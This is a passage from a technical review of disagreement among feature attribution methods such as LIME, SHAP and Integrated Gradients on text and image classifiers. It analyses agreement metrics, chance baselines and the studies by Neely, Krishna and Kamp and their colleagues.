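Integrated Gradients never ranks first at a quarter or a half, but it has the best deletion curve because it removes $x_3$ and then $x_4$, which lowers the output to 0.4. It also has the worst insertion curve, below the random average. SHAP has the best insertion curve but a worse deletion curve than a random order. Using the area under a curve avoids choosing a single threshold, but which method comes first still depends on whether features are removed or added. Real networks can show similar splits. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, RISE does best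 on insertion and the paper's proposed method does best on deletion.

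## Five methods compared on a recurrent network and DistilBERT

In an early study on text, *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five attribution methods and attention weights on two kinds of classifier. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau over every token, with no cut-off. They wanted to test researchers' common practice of judging a new explanation by how well its ranking correlates with those of established methods.

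### Judging an explanation by its agreement with others

The habit began with a dispute about attention. A classifier with an attention layer gives each token a weight, and its prediction depends on the weighted sum of the tokens' vectors. Researchers often displayed these weights as an explanation of the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that weights that explain a prediction should correlate with other measures of importance.

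Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time, in both directions, and keeps a running summary. They computed tau between its attention weights and both the gradient and the change in output after removing a single word. On IMDb film reviews, the mean was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for removal. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the means were between 0.05 and 0.14. Agreement was much higher in a simpler network without recurrence, at about 0.65 for gradients on both datasets.

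Besides measuring these correlations, Jain and Wallace searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the learned weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", and the model's output was 0.01 both times. They also warned that gradients and word removal are not enough to interpret a neural network. On the BiLSTM, at least, those two measures correlated with each other more strongly than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

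Later papers tried to increase the correlation. Mohankumar and colleagues, for example, changed how a BiLSTM forms its internal vectors and showed that its attention weights then correlated better with Integrated Gradients. Neely and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation". It makes sense only if the established methods are a reliable standard, and agreement among them would be one sign of that.

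### The 2021 comparison

Neely and colleagues tested LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP (also called GradientSHAP) and Deep-SHAP, which approximates Shapley values using DeepLIFT. They also used raw attention weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. The BiLSTM had about 13 million parameters and DistilBERT about 67 million.

In two of the five datasets, the models classify single texts as positive or negative. SST-2 has sentences from film reviews, and IMDb has whole reviews, here of up to 240 tokens. The other three datasets have pairs of texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decide whether one sentence implies another, and in the Quora dataset, they decide whether two questions are duplicates. Neely and colleagues trained three copies of each model per dataset from different random seeds and explained predictions for 500 test items. They used the padding token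 as the baseline for methods that needed one, and 1,000 masks for LIME.

The averages exclude two comparisons, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT, so high agreement within these pairs reflects shared code and formulas more than independent confirmation. Mean tau over the remaining eight comparisons among the non-attention methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Including the two excluded pairs would have raised the means to 0.50 and 0.19.

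| Dataset | Eight comparisons: BiLSTM | Eight comparisons: DistilBERT | LIME and Integrated Gradients: BiLSTM | LIME and Integrated Gradients: DistilBERT | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP: BiLSTM | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP: DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (single texts) | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 (single texts) | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| MNLI (text pairs) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
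| SNLI (text pairs) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Quora (text pairs) | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

A tau of 0.11 means two methods put about 55% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On IMDb, the tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.65 on the BiLSTM (83% of pairs in the same order) and 0.105 on DistilBERT (55%).

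On the BiLSTM, the methods agreed far better on single texts (mean agreement 0.66) than on text pairs (0.27). On DistilBERT, the two means were nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.11. The methods coincide on linear models, so they may have agreed on sentiment with the BiLSTM because it comes close to adding up the contributions of separate words. The study did not test this.

The low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is more surprising because both are meant to approximate Shapley values. On DistilBERT their mean tau was 0.09, slightly below the average for the eight comparisons. Neely and colleagues also tried attention flow, which traces attention through the layers. Other researchers had shown that it is a Shapley value too, but its tau with Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP was at most 0.23 on any dataset. A paper that reports "SHAP values" therefore needs to specify which version produced them.

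DistilBERT is larger and deeper than the recurrent network and was pretrained on much more text, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the transformer architecture. DistilBERT was also more accurate on all five datasets, with 78% against 67% on MNLI, even though its explanations agreed less.

Noise probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP perform nearly the same calculation, yet their mean tau fell from 0.82 on the BiLSTM to 0.48 on DistilBERT. The highest tau that unrelated methods could realistically reach on DistilBERT may therefore be well below 1. LIME is also noisy on long reviews, where it estimates up to 240 coefficients from 1,000 masked texts. Running each method twice on the same text would have shown how much of the disagreement came from noise.

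Tau's sensitivity to the order of unimportant tokens also lowers the figures. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, shows an SST-2 sentence for which nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically" and the heatmaps look much alike, yet the average tau is 0.01. This sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, since tau was 0.50 for LIME and Integrated Gradients on the BiLSTM with sentences from the same dataset. Krishna and colleagues also found wide disagreement on text even when they compared only the top features.

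### Does agreement measure quality?

Neely and colleagues argue against using agreement to score attribution methods, because doing so presupposes one ideal ranking that every good method should approach, and they doubt that there is one. A ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may summarise that behaviour equally faithfully. For example, if a prediction depends on a contradiction between two words, it is unclear which word should rank higher. If agreement were the right standard, it would also follow that at most one of the methods comes close to explaining DistilBERT.

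Their own table seems to offer a stronger argument. On DistilBERT, attention rollout had a mean tau of 0.17 with the other five methods. Excluding the two related pairs, no other method averaged more than 0.13. Judged by agreement, attention rollout would therefore be the best of the six methods, even though it produces the same map for every class. The margin is small, but a sensible measure of quality should not rank rollout first. On the BiLSTM, attention ranked last for agreement.

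Neely and colleagues also checked the BiLSTM's attention more directly by training versions that gave every token equal attention. The accuracy of these versions was within one percentage point of the originals on all five datasets, so the learned weights contributed very little to accuracy. This is a better reason to distrust the weights as explanations than a low tau with LIME.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a method is wrong, either. In the four-feature example, the Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were both exact, yet their rank correlation was −0.6. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when methods share choices such as the baseline and the perturbations, because otherwise they measure different quantities.

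However, Neely and colleagues ran no faithfulness tests, so they did not show that the rankings they compared were equally faithful. A tau of 0.11 is equally consistent with only one of the five methods being faithful.

Some evidence suggests that the order of related words is close to arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment with ten copies of DistilBERT, each with a little random noise added to its attention weights. Attention-based token rankings had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.64 across the copies, and 88% of the 59 neighbouring token pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Neighbours such as "very" and "good" express a sentiment jointly, so a tiny change can decide which ranks higher. This is only indirect evidence for several near-equivalent rankings, because the experiment compares slightly different models under one method. The 88% also depends on the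 amount of noise. The corresponding figure was 14.5% for copies that differed through ordinary fine-tuning.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether a method that disagrees with the others is more likely to be wrong. They trained BERT and a newer variant, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. Over many sequences, the top-ranked token should therefore fall equally often on each position. They measured how far each method's distribution of top-ranked positions was from uniform, and how far it was from those of the other five methods.

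In all six combinations of three datasets and two models, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased towards certain positions. The same was true of bias towards certain tokens in four of the six. The plain gradient was usually the outlier on position. Kamp and colleagues found a similar pattern on real sentences about cause and effect, but on those that do express a cause, the outlier was Integrated Gradients for BERT and a version of SHAP for ModernBERT.

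A method far from the rest therefore deserves some suspicion, but the methods closest to the others were not clearly the least biased. The result also depends on which methods are compared. If five of the six had shared a bias, the unbiased one would have looked like the outlier. The distances compare distributions over a whole dataset, so two methods with the same distribution of top positions could still pick different words in every sentence.

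The alternatives to agreement also have problems. Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests of each method in 2021, and in 2022 added that people should check whether explanations match human intuition for the task. Matching intuition seems a poor test of faithfulness. The LIME explanation that picked out "Posting" and "Host" in a newsgroup post was useful because it did not match what a person would have chosen. Faithfulness tests are closer to the goal, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they are not equivalent and that choosing one requires a reason. These tests can also fail to identify a bad method. On Kamp and colleagues' random data, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, including the heavily biased plain gradient, because the models had learned nothing that removing words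 could disrupt.

### Agreement on larger language models

The closest recent measurement on a classifier comes from Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*. Their model has about 400 million parameters, six times as many as DistilBERT, and assigns medical abstracts to five categories without training on that task. They used the Jaccard index of the top 20 tokens to compare SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient times input, and a combination of attention and gradients.

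The mean index was 0.27, and for SHAP and LIME it was 0.31. For lists of equal length, these values correspond to sharing about 43% and 47% of the tokens. Two random lists of 20 tokens from a text of 200 would have an index of about 0.05, so the methods probably agreed much more than they would by chance.

These figures come from only five abstracts, one per category. The index for SHAP and LIME ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 across them. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods agree better in categories where the model is more accurate, but one abstract per category is too few to establish that. Some published values are impossible for two lists of exactly 20 different tokens. An index of 0.5, for example, would require 13.3 shared tokens. Repeated words may have been counted only once.

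*PLEX* (2025) introduces a method for explaining classifiers built on large language models and compares it with LIME on emotion detection. The two methods ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time, but shared only 55% of the top two words and about 50% of the top three. The overlap rose steadily for longer lists, which the paper treats as a sign that the methods converge. Overlap expected by chance also rises with list length, so the increase alone is weak evidence of convergence.

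*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME with a version of Integrated Gradients on generative models, using Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions and then wrote five explanations for each answer. The study used each attribution method to score the prompt's tokens for the answer and for each explanation, then ranked the explanations by how well their scores correlated with the answer's.

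Over 10,880 questions, the two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time and shared about 60% of their top three. Random rankings of the five candidates would match at the same rates, so these figures show no agreement beyond chance, although Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. When they trained models to write explanations that scored better under one method, the gains mostly did not carry over to the other. These results compare rankings of whole explanations, and two methods could rank explanations differently while still picking many of the same tokens.

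Summarisation studies are a weaker substitute for evidence from classification. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, compared DeepLIFT, LIME, Grad-SHAP and attention on two transformers, with 500 news articles for each, and found significant disagreement over which sentences mattered. They reduced the disagreement by splitting articles into segments and explaining each segment separately. Shorter inputs can raise top-k overlap by chance, so that measure alone would not show that the explanations improved.

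None of this work repeats the 2021 design on a larger model, using the same texts and computing tau over all tokens, so it is still unclear whether agreement keeps falling as models grow.

The practice that Neely and colleagues criticised has returned in a new form, with SHAP as the standard for judging explanations that language models write about themselves. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) compares the sentences that language models rank as most important in 1,230 transcripts with the top ten by SHAP value. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes a similar comparison on financial data in tables. Gemma-2-9B's statements about whether a feature raised or lowered its prediction matched the SHAP values 50% of the time, and 57% when it also had to give reasons. The paper attributes the mismatch to the models' assumptions about what the feature names mean. That may well be right,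 but comparison with SHAP alone cannot show whether the model's statement or the SHAP value is wrong.

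## Six methods compared on news articles and photographs

Neely and colleagues compared complete rankings, including the order of words that hardly matter. Krishna and colleagues, who named the "disagreement problem", also compared the top features separately, because the 25 data scientists they interviewed looked at those.

The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree when they had different top features, ranked the same top features differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. They gave less weight to raw scores. In the four-feature example, Shapley values add up to 15.9 and gradient times input to 75.9, so a score of 4 means something different in each. Eighty-four percent of the interviewees said they ran into disagreements in their everyday work.

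The paper first appeared in 2022, and the final version came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Most of the changed numbers concern tabular data. For example, the final version explains predictions for 1,198 criminal defendants instead of 1,482, and counts six types of model instead of eight. The set-ups for news articles and photographs stayed the same, except that the final version drops cosine distance as a second measure of disagreement for photographs.

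Krishna and colleagues tested two perturbation-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, and four gradient-based ones: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

### News articles: similar words in a different order

The text classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network like Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM. It sorted sentences from the AG News collection into four news categories with 91% accuracy. Krishna and colleagues explained its predictions for 7,600 test items and compared the top 11 words from each explanation, about a quarter of the average text.

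The plain gradient and gradient times input had a top-k overlap of 0.61, which the paper gives as an example of relatively good agreement. They shared between six and seven of their top 11 words, compared with the 2.75 expected by chance in a text of 44 words. But rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average the two lists in such a pair had the same word in the same place at most about once in 11 places.

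The paper describes this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but "positions" would be more accurate than "features", because a word that both methods select but rank differently counts as a disagreement. Suppose two methods each list their top 11 words in the same order, except that the second puts an extra word first. Every other word moves down one place and the last drops off. The two lists still share ten words, but rank agreement is zero.

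If the order of the shared words were random, each would have a one in 11 chance of being in the same place in both lists. The expected rank agreement would then be the overlap divided by 11, or about 0.06 for an overlap of 0.61. Values below 0.1 are therefore not far from what two methods would produce if they agreed fairly well on which words to select but not at all on their order. Many small shifts in the words' positions could equally produce such values.

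The final version of the paper adds a softer measure, weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses. If $r_A(i)$ and $r_B(i)$ are the ranks of feature $i$ in the two lists, it equals

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in A\cap B}\left(1-\frac{|r_A(i)-r_B(i)|}{k}\right).$$

Krishna and colleagues report it only for tabular data, where it was higher than strict rank agreement. The table below shows how the three measures would behave on a text of 44 words.

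| Measure for the top 11 of 44 words | Two random rankings | 61% overlap, shared words in random order | One extra word in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | 25% | 61% | 91% |
| Rank agreement | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Weighted rank agreement | 17% | 41% | 83% |

Strict rank agreement is lower in the last column than in the middle one, although the lists in the last column are far more alike. Weighted rank agreement ranks the columns sensibly, but some of it can arise by chance, so a score of 41% would not show that the methods agree about order.

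The right measure depends on how the explanation is displayed. If a screen highlights 11 words in a single colour, the reader doesn't see their order, so overlap is the relevant figure. If the reader sees a ranked list, an overlap of 0.61 overstates how well the methods agree.

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if fewer than 75% of the features agree, whether they are measuring overlap, rank agreement or pairwise rank agreement. Two random rankings of the words in a 44-word text would score about 25%, 2% and 50% on these measures, respectively, so a score below 75% means much less for rank agreement than for the other two.

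### Which methods agreed on text

LIME's rank correlation with the other five methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged only 0.113. The gradient-based methods correlated better with one another, although researchers later found the opposite grouping on another text task.

Sampling noise could lower the figures for LIME and KernelSHAP, since both estimate one coefficient per word from 500 masked texts, a tenth of the default in LIME's text software. Krishna and colleagues found that the explanations changed little with more samples, so noise is probably not the main reason the figures are low. Noise also would not explain why KernelSHAP did worse than LIME with the same number of masks.

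A more likely reason is how the methods weight masked texts. KernelSHAP gives masks that keep a given number of words the same total weight as masks that hide that number, so half of the weight goes to texts that have lost most of their words. LIME's default weights favour lightly masked texts, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad describe the network only near the complete text. If Krishna and colleagues kept LIME's defaults, LIME had more in common with those two methods than KernelSHAP did. They did not test this explanation.

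Both averages are well below the mean tau of 0.43 that Neely and colleagues found on the BiLSTM, even though Spearman's rho is usually larger than tau for the same pair of rankings. The choice of methods probably accounts for part of the gap. All five attribution methods in that study estimate how much a word's presence changes the output compared with its absence. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad instead measure how fast the output would change if the word's vector changed slightly.

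This split is clear in the tabular results. On the COMPAS data, which describe criminal defendants by seven features, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed only weakly. Overlap for the top five COMPAS features looks high partly because two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average.

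On news articles, though, the plain gradient and gradient times input had an overlap of 0.61 despite belonging to different pairs. A defendant's features can be zero or very large, so multiplying by them changes the ranking a great deal. Word vectors may differ less in size, so multiplying by them would change it less.

Krishna and colleagues also compared overlaps for the top 3, 7 and 11 words. Gradient-based methods overlapped more with one another than with LIME and KernelSHAP, most clearly in the longer lists. Chance cannot explain why the gap widened, because longer lists raise the overlap expected by chance for every pair, which leaves less room for pairs to differ.

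### Photographs with two or three regions

The image classifier was ResNet-18, a small residual network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection with 70% accuracy. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on it:

| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |
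| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |

These figures depend heavily on the superpixels. The network was trained on ImageNet, but the 1,449 test photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2012, in which annotators had outlined the objects by hand. Krishna and colleagues used those outlines as the superpixels, whereas LIME's software normally generates them with a segmentation algorithm.

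The paper does not give the average number of superpixels per photograph, but the collection's official guide gives enough information to calculate one. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012) lists 3,422 outlined objects in 1,449 validation photographs, or 2.4 per photograph. Each photograph comes with one map that outlines every object separately and another that merges objects of the same class, such as two horses. The second map has about 1.5 classes per photograph. Counting the background as a region, LIME and KernelSHAP had an average of 3.4 features to rank if the paper used the first map, or 2.5 if it used the second. A narrow border region around the objects may have added one more.

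Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs had about 60 superpixels each. When an image has only two or three superpixels, a quarter of them is less than one region, so these results don't measure how well top-quarter explanations agree.

The paper gives no value of $k$ for the photographs either, but the results show that $k$ was not 1 for every photograph. With a single selected region, overlap and rank agreement would be identical, but they are 0.95 and 0.85. The next table shows the lowest average overlap that two random rankings could have for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, assuming that every photograph has at least one object and some background, and that overlap counts as 100% when both lists include every region.

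| Regions in each photograph | Average number | Chance overlap, $k=2$ | Chance overlap, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per class, plus background | 2.5 | at least 81% | at least 94% |
| One per class, plus background and border | 3.5 | at least 57% | at least 86% |
| One per object, plus background | 3.4 | at least 59% | at least 82% |
| One per object, plus background and border | 4.4 | at least 46% | at least 69% |

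For $k = 2$, the overlap expected by chance is between about half and 85% of the reported 0.95. For $k = 3$ with merged classes and no border region, it is almost all of the 0.95. An overlap of 0.95 is therefore much less impressive here than it would be for 49 of 196 patches, where the overlap expected by chance is 0.25.

The rank correlation of 0.90 is better evidence, because its chance level is zero and it does not depend on $k$. LIME and KernelSHAP did rank the regions similarly, but this was almost inevitable with so few regions.

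Take a photograph with one object $O$ and a background $B$. Write $f(O)$ for the output when only the object is visible and $f(B)$ for the output when only the background is. The Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_O = \tfrac12\big[f(O)-f(\varnothing)+f(\{O,B\})-f(B)\big],$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac12\big[f(B)-f(\varnothing)+f(\{O,B\})-f(O)\big],$$

and subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$\phi_O-\phi_B = f(O)-f(B).$$

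LIME's regression gives the same difference. Of the four possible masks, only "object alone" and "background alone" treat the two regions differently. If these two masks have equal weight and the regression has no penalty, the best fit reproduces the difference between their outputs exactly. The two methods must therefore rank object and background by value in the same order for any network.

Negative scores can still make the two rankings differ when features are ranked by magnitude, as Krishna and colleagues' top features are. For example, KernelSHAP might give the object 0.5 and the background −0.3, while LIME gives them 0.3 and −0.5. The difference is 0.8 in both cases, but KernelSHAP ranks the object first and LIME ranks the background first. If both scores are positive under both methods, the rankings must match.

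The photographs average 1.48 classes each, so with merged classes and no border region, at least 52% of them would have had exactly two regions. For those photographs, much of the agreement follows from arithmetic. With three or more regions, LIME's default weights can produce a different order from KernelSHAP's.

The small number of regions also removes most of the sampling noise. Three regions allow only eight masks, so the 100 that Krishna and colleagues drew for each photograph would nearly always include all eight. For a 44-word news article, 500 masks cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

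### Pixel scores from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

For the gradient-based methods, Krishna and colleagues kept individual pixels as the features. They calculated only the rank correlation because they considered a list of top pixels to have little meaning. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so their pixel rankings were unrelated. At ResNet-18's usual input size of 224 × 224, a photograph has 50,176 pixels, and two random rankings of that many would typically have a correlation within 0.01 of zero. Other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly.

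The experiment can't establish that perturbation-based methods agree on images while gradient-based methods don't, because the two comparisons differ in both the methods and the features. LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of regression to the same kind of masked image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad measure different quantities, and only Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

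The size of the features could account for a large part of the contrast. Suppose each of two maps consists of a signal that is constant within a region, the same in both maps, plus noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and from map to map. If the correlation between single pixels is $r$, the correlation between averages over regions of $m$ pixels is

$$R = \frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. For $r = 0.001$, it gives these values:

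| Feature | Pixels per feature | Correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1 | 0.001 |
| Square patch of 14 × 14 pixels | 196 | 0.16 |
| One of 60 superpixels | about 840 | 0.46 |
| One of 3.4 outlined regions | about 14,900 | 0.94 |

Two maps with a pixel correlation of 0.001 could therefore agree almost perfectly about the outlined regions. Averaging helps less in real maps than the formula predicts, because neighbouring pixels share some of their noise. A correlation of 0.001 could also mean that the maps have no signal in common, in which case averaging would not help at all.

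Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may vary with the granularity of the features. That seems right for images, but testing it would require scoring the same pair of methods on pixels, patches and superpixels. Their extra tabular experiments come closer to such a test because they use the same six methods throughout. Disagreement did not differ drastically between a dataset with 7 features and one with 128, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the one with 128. However, this compares different datasets rather than one dataset divided more finely.

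Garreau and Mardaoui avoid the mismatch when they compare Integrated Gradients with LIME, because both methods score the same superpixels. Their results for photographs correspond to an overlap of only 52% to 60% of the top five superpixels, though this is far above chance.

Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, take a similar approach with ten attribution methods on ResNet-18. They average the pixel scores within patches of 14 × 14 pixels and keep the top 20 patches, about 8% of a photograph at the usual size. They aim to combine the methods' rankings, so they don't report how much the methods overlap, but they do test whether combining rankings that disagree gives a better ranking.

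On ImageNet, a simple average of the ten methods scored 0.37 on a masking test in which lower is better, worse than the best single method's 0.34. Xu and colleagues got scores of 0.30 to 0.32 by first selecting only explanations whose differences fitted a statistical model of random error, then combining those by voting rules. Averaging all ten methods did not cancel out their errors, so disagreement between methods doesn't behave like random error in general.

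### How data scientists chose between explanations

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%, often because of the method's theory or popularity rather than the explanation itself. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

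## What happens when the number of highlighted words changes

Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words of every news article, and a different number might have changed their results. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested this on text in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) by varying $k$, the number of highlighted tokens, and then deriving a separate $k$ from each explanation.

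### Six methods on short sentence pairs

They trained DistilBERT on e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI sentence pairs in which annotators marked the words that justified the label. The texts average 21 tokens, of which annotators highlighted about four. The six methods were LIME, Partition SHAP (a version of SHAP that masks words in nested groups), the plain gradient, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with and without multiplication by the input. The version with multiplication is closer to Sundararajan and colleagues' definition.

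To compare selections, Kamp and colleagues introduced agreement@k. The relevance $r(w)$ of a token is the share of methods that select it, and agreement@k is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selects:

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{\sum_w r(w)}{|\{w : r(w) > 0\}|}.$$

Suppose two methods each select $k$ tokens and share $m$ of them. The shared tokens have relevance 1 and the other $2(k-m)$ have relevance ½, so the numerator is $m + (k-m) = k$. The denominator is $2k-m$. With the top-k overlap $s = m/k$,

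$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{2k-m} = \frac{1}{2-s}.$$

For two methods, the measure therefore can't fall below 0.5, even if they share no tokens. Two random selections, each containing a quarter of the tokens, score about 0.57. The measure equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index, so an average agreement of 0.61 corresponds to an average Jaccard index of 0.22.

Of the 15 pairs of methods, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, especially at small $k$. The nine pairs that included gradient times input or the unmultiplied Integrated Gradients agreed least, and the other five were in between.

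Agreement in the weaker pairs rose with $k$, but some rise is inevitable because chance agreement also rises. In a text of 21 tokens, two random selections score about 0.52 at $k=1$, 0.57 at $k=5$ and 0.66 at $k=10$. LIME and Partition SHAP agreed well even at small $k$, where the chance level is lowest, so chance can't explain their high agreement there.

This grouping contradicts the results on news articles, where gradient-based methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP. The two studies differ in classifier, text length and SHAP version, any of which could explain the contradiction. LIME also has fewer coefficients to estimate for 21 tokens than for 44 words, which should make its scores less noisy.

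The transformer architecture alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the older pattern again in two relatives of BERT. Kendall's tau was about 0.45 between attention and gradient times input, and close to zero or negative between LIME and the other methods. However, they gave LIME only 128 masks per text, far fewer than its software's default, so noise may have lowered its agreement.

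### A separate cut-off for each text

A fixed $k$ does not depend on where the scores drop sharply, so it can include tokens with very low scores. Kamp and colleagues instead treated the scores along a text as a curve and selected its peaks. A token is a peak if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and higher than the average for the text. The number of selected tokens therefore varies by text and by method.

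This rule changes which tokens are selected as well as how many. Two neighbouring tokens can never both be peaks, so in a phrase like "a man in a suit" a high-scoring word may be left out because the word next to it scores higher. A weaker peak elsewhere can be selected even if its score is outside the top $k$.

The table shows how much agreement with the other methods increased when peaks replaced a fixed $k$.

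| Gain over a fixed $k$ of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, unmultiplied | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Part of the largest gain comes from selecting more tokens. The peak rule selects about seven tokens for gradient times input and between four and eight for the other methods. Going from one token to that many would raise agreement by about 0.05 by chance alone. There was no gain above $k=5$.

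Five tokens is roughly a quarter of 21. At that size, fitting the cut-off to each text barely changed agreement, so a badly chosen $k$ is probably not the main reason these methods disagree on short texts. This doesn't show that a quarter is the right share, because the texts ranged from 5 to 113 tokens and a fixed $k$ of 5 selected all of the shortest and 4% of the longest. Kamp and colleagues compared only agreement, so it is unclear whether a fixed or a fitted cut-off better identifies the tokens DistilBERT relied on. They did not test long documents or images, where a quarter means dozens of words or patches.

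### Peaks in shuffled scores

A year later, the same researchers found a problem with the peak rule (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*). They shuffled each method's scores within every text and measured how well the peaks of the original scores agreed with those of the shuffled ones. A method should agree better with other methods than with its own shuffled scores.

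| Method | Peaks per text | Agreement with own shuffled scores | Agreement with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.56–0.78 |
| LIME | 5.3 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.78 |
| Plain gradient | 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Gradient times input | 6.8 | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients, unmultiplied | 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.58–0.59 |

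Unmultiplied Integrated Gradients never beat its baseline, and gradient times input barely did. These are the two methods the peak rule was meant to help.

The baseline is slightly too strict for them because it compares two large selections, whereas most of the other methods have fewer peaks. For selections the size of Integrated Gradients' and Partition SHAP's (7.3 and 4.5 tokens), chance agreement is closer to 0.57 than to 0.60. Scores of 0.58 and 0.59 would still be barely above chance.

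The number of peaks also suggests that these scores are close to noise. If the scores in a text were independent and symmetric around their mean, the probability that a token would be a peak is

$$\int_{1/2}^{1} u^2\,du = \frac{7}{24} \approx 29\%,$$

where $u$ is the token's percentile and $u^2$ is the probability that both neighbours score lower. The follow-up counts 24.4 tokens per text on average, which gives about seven peaks, close to the figures for the two weak methods. Scores that aren't noise could produce the same number, but Partition SHAP and the plain gradient have clearly fewer peaks.

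Kamp and colleagues suggest raising the threshold from the mean of all scores to the mean of the positive scores. This removes tokens that count as peaks only because their neighbours have more negative scores. The average number of selected tokens falls to between 3.3 and 4.6, close to the four that people highlight, and every method beats its shuffled baseline.

### Single words and phrases

In the follow-up, Kamp and colleagues also tested whether methods that select different words still select the same phrases. In one 13-token example with $k=4$, no two methods selected the same four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one selection. Many of the differences were between words in the same phrase. The researchers looked at 1,963 two-word phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and gradient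 times input selected the determiner in 899 of those 1,951.

They divided the texts into phrases with a parser and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected token. With the original peak rule, average agreement between pairs of methods rose from 0.61 on tokens to 0.69 on phrases. The random baselines were 0.54 and 0.57, respectively, so the improvement on phrases looks substantial.

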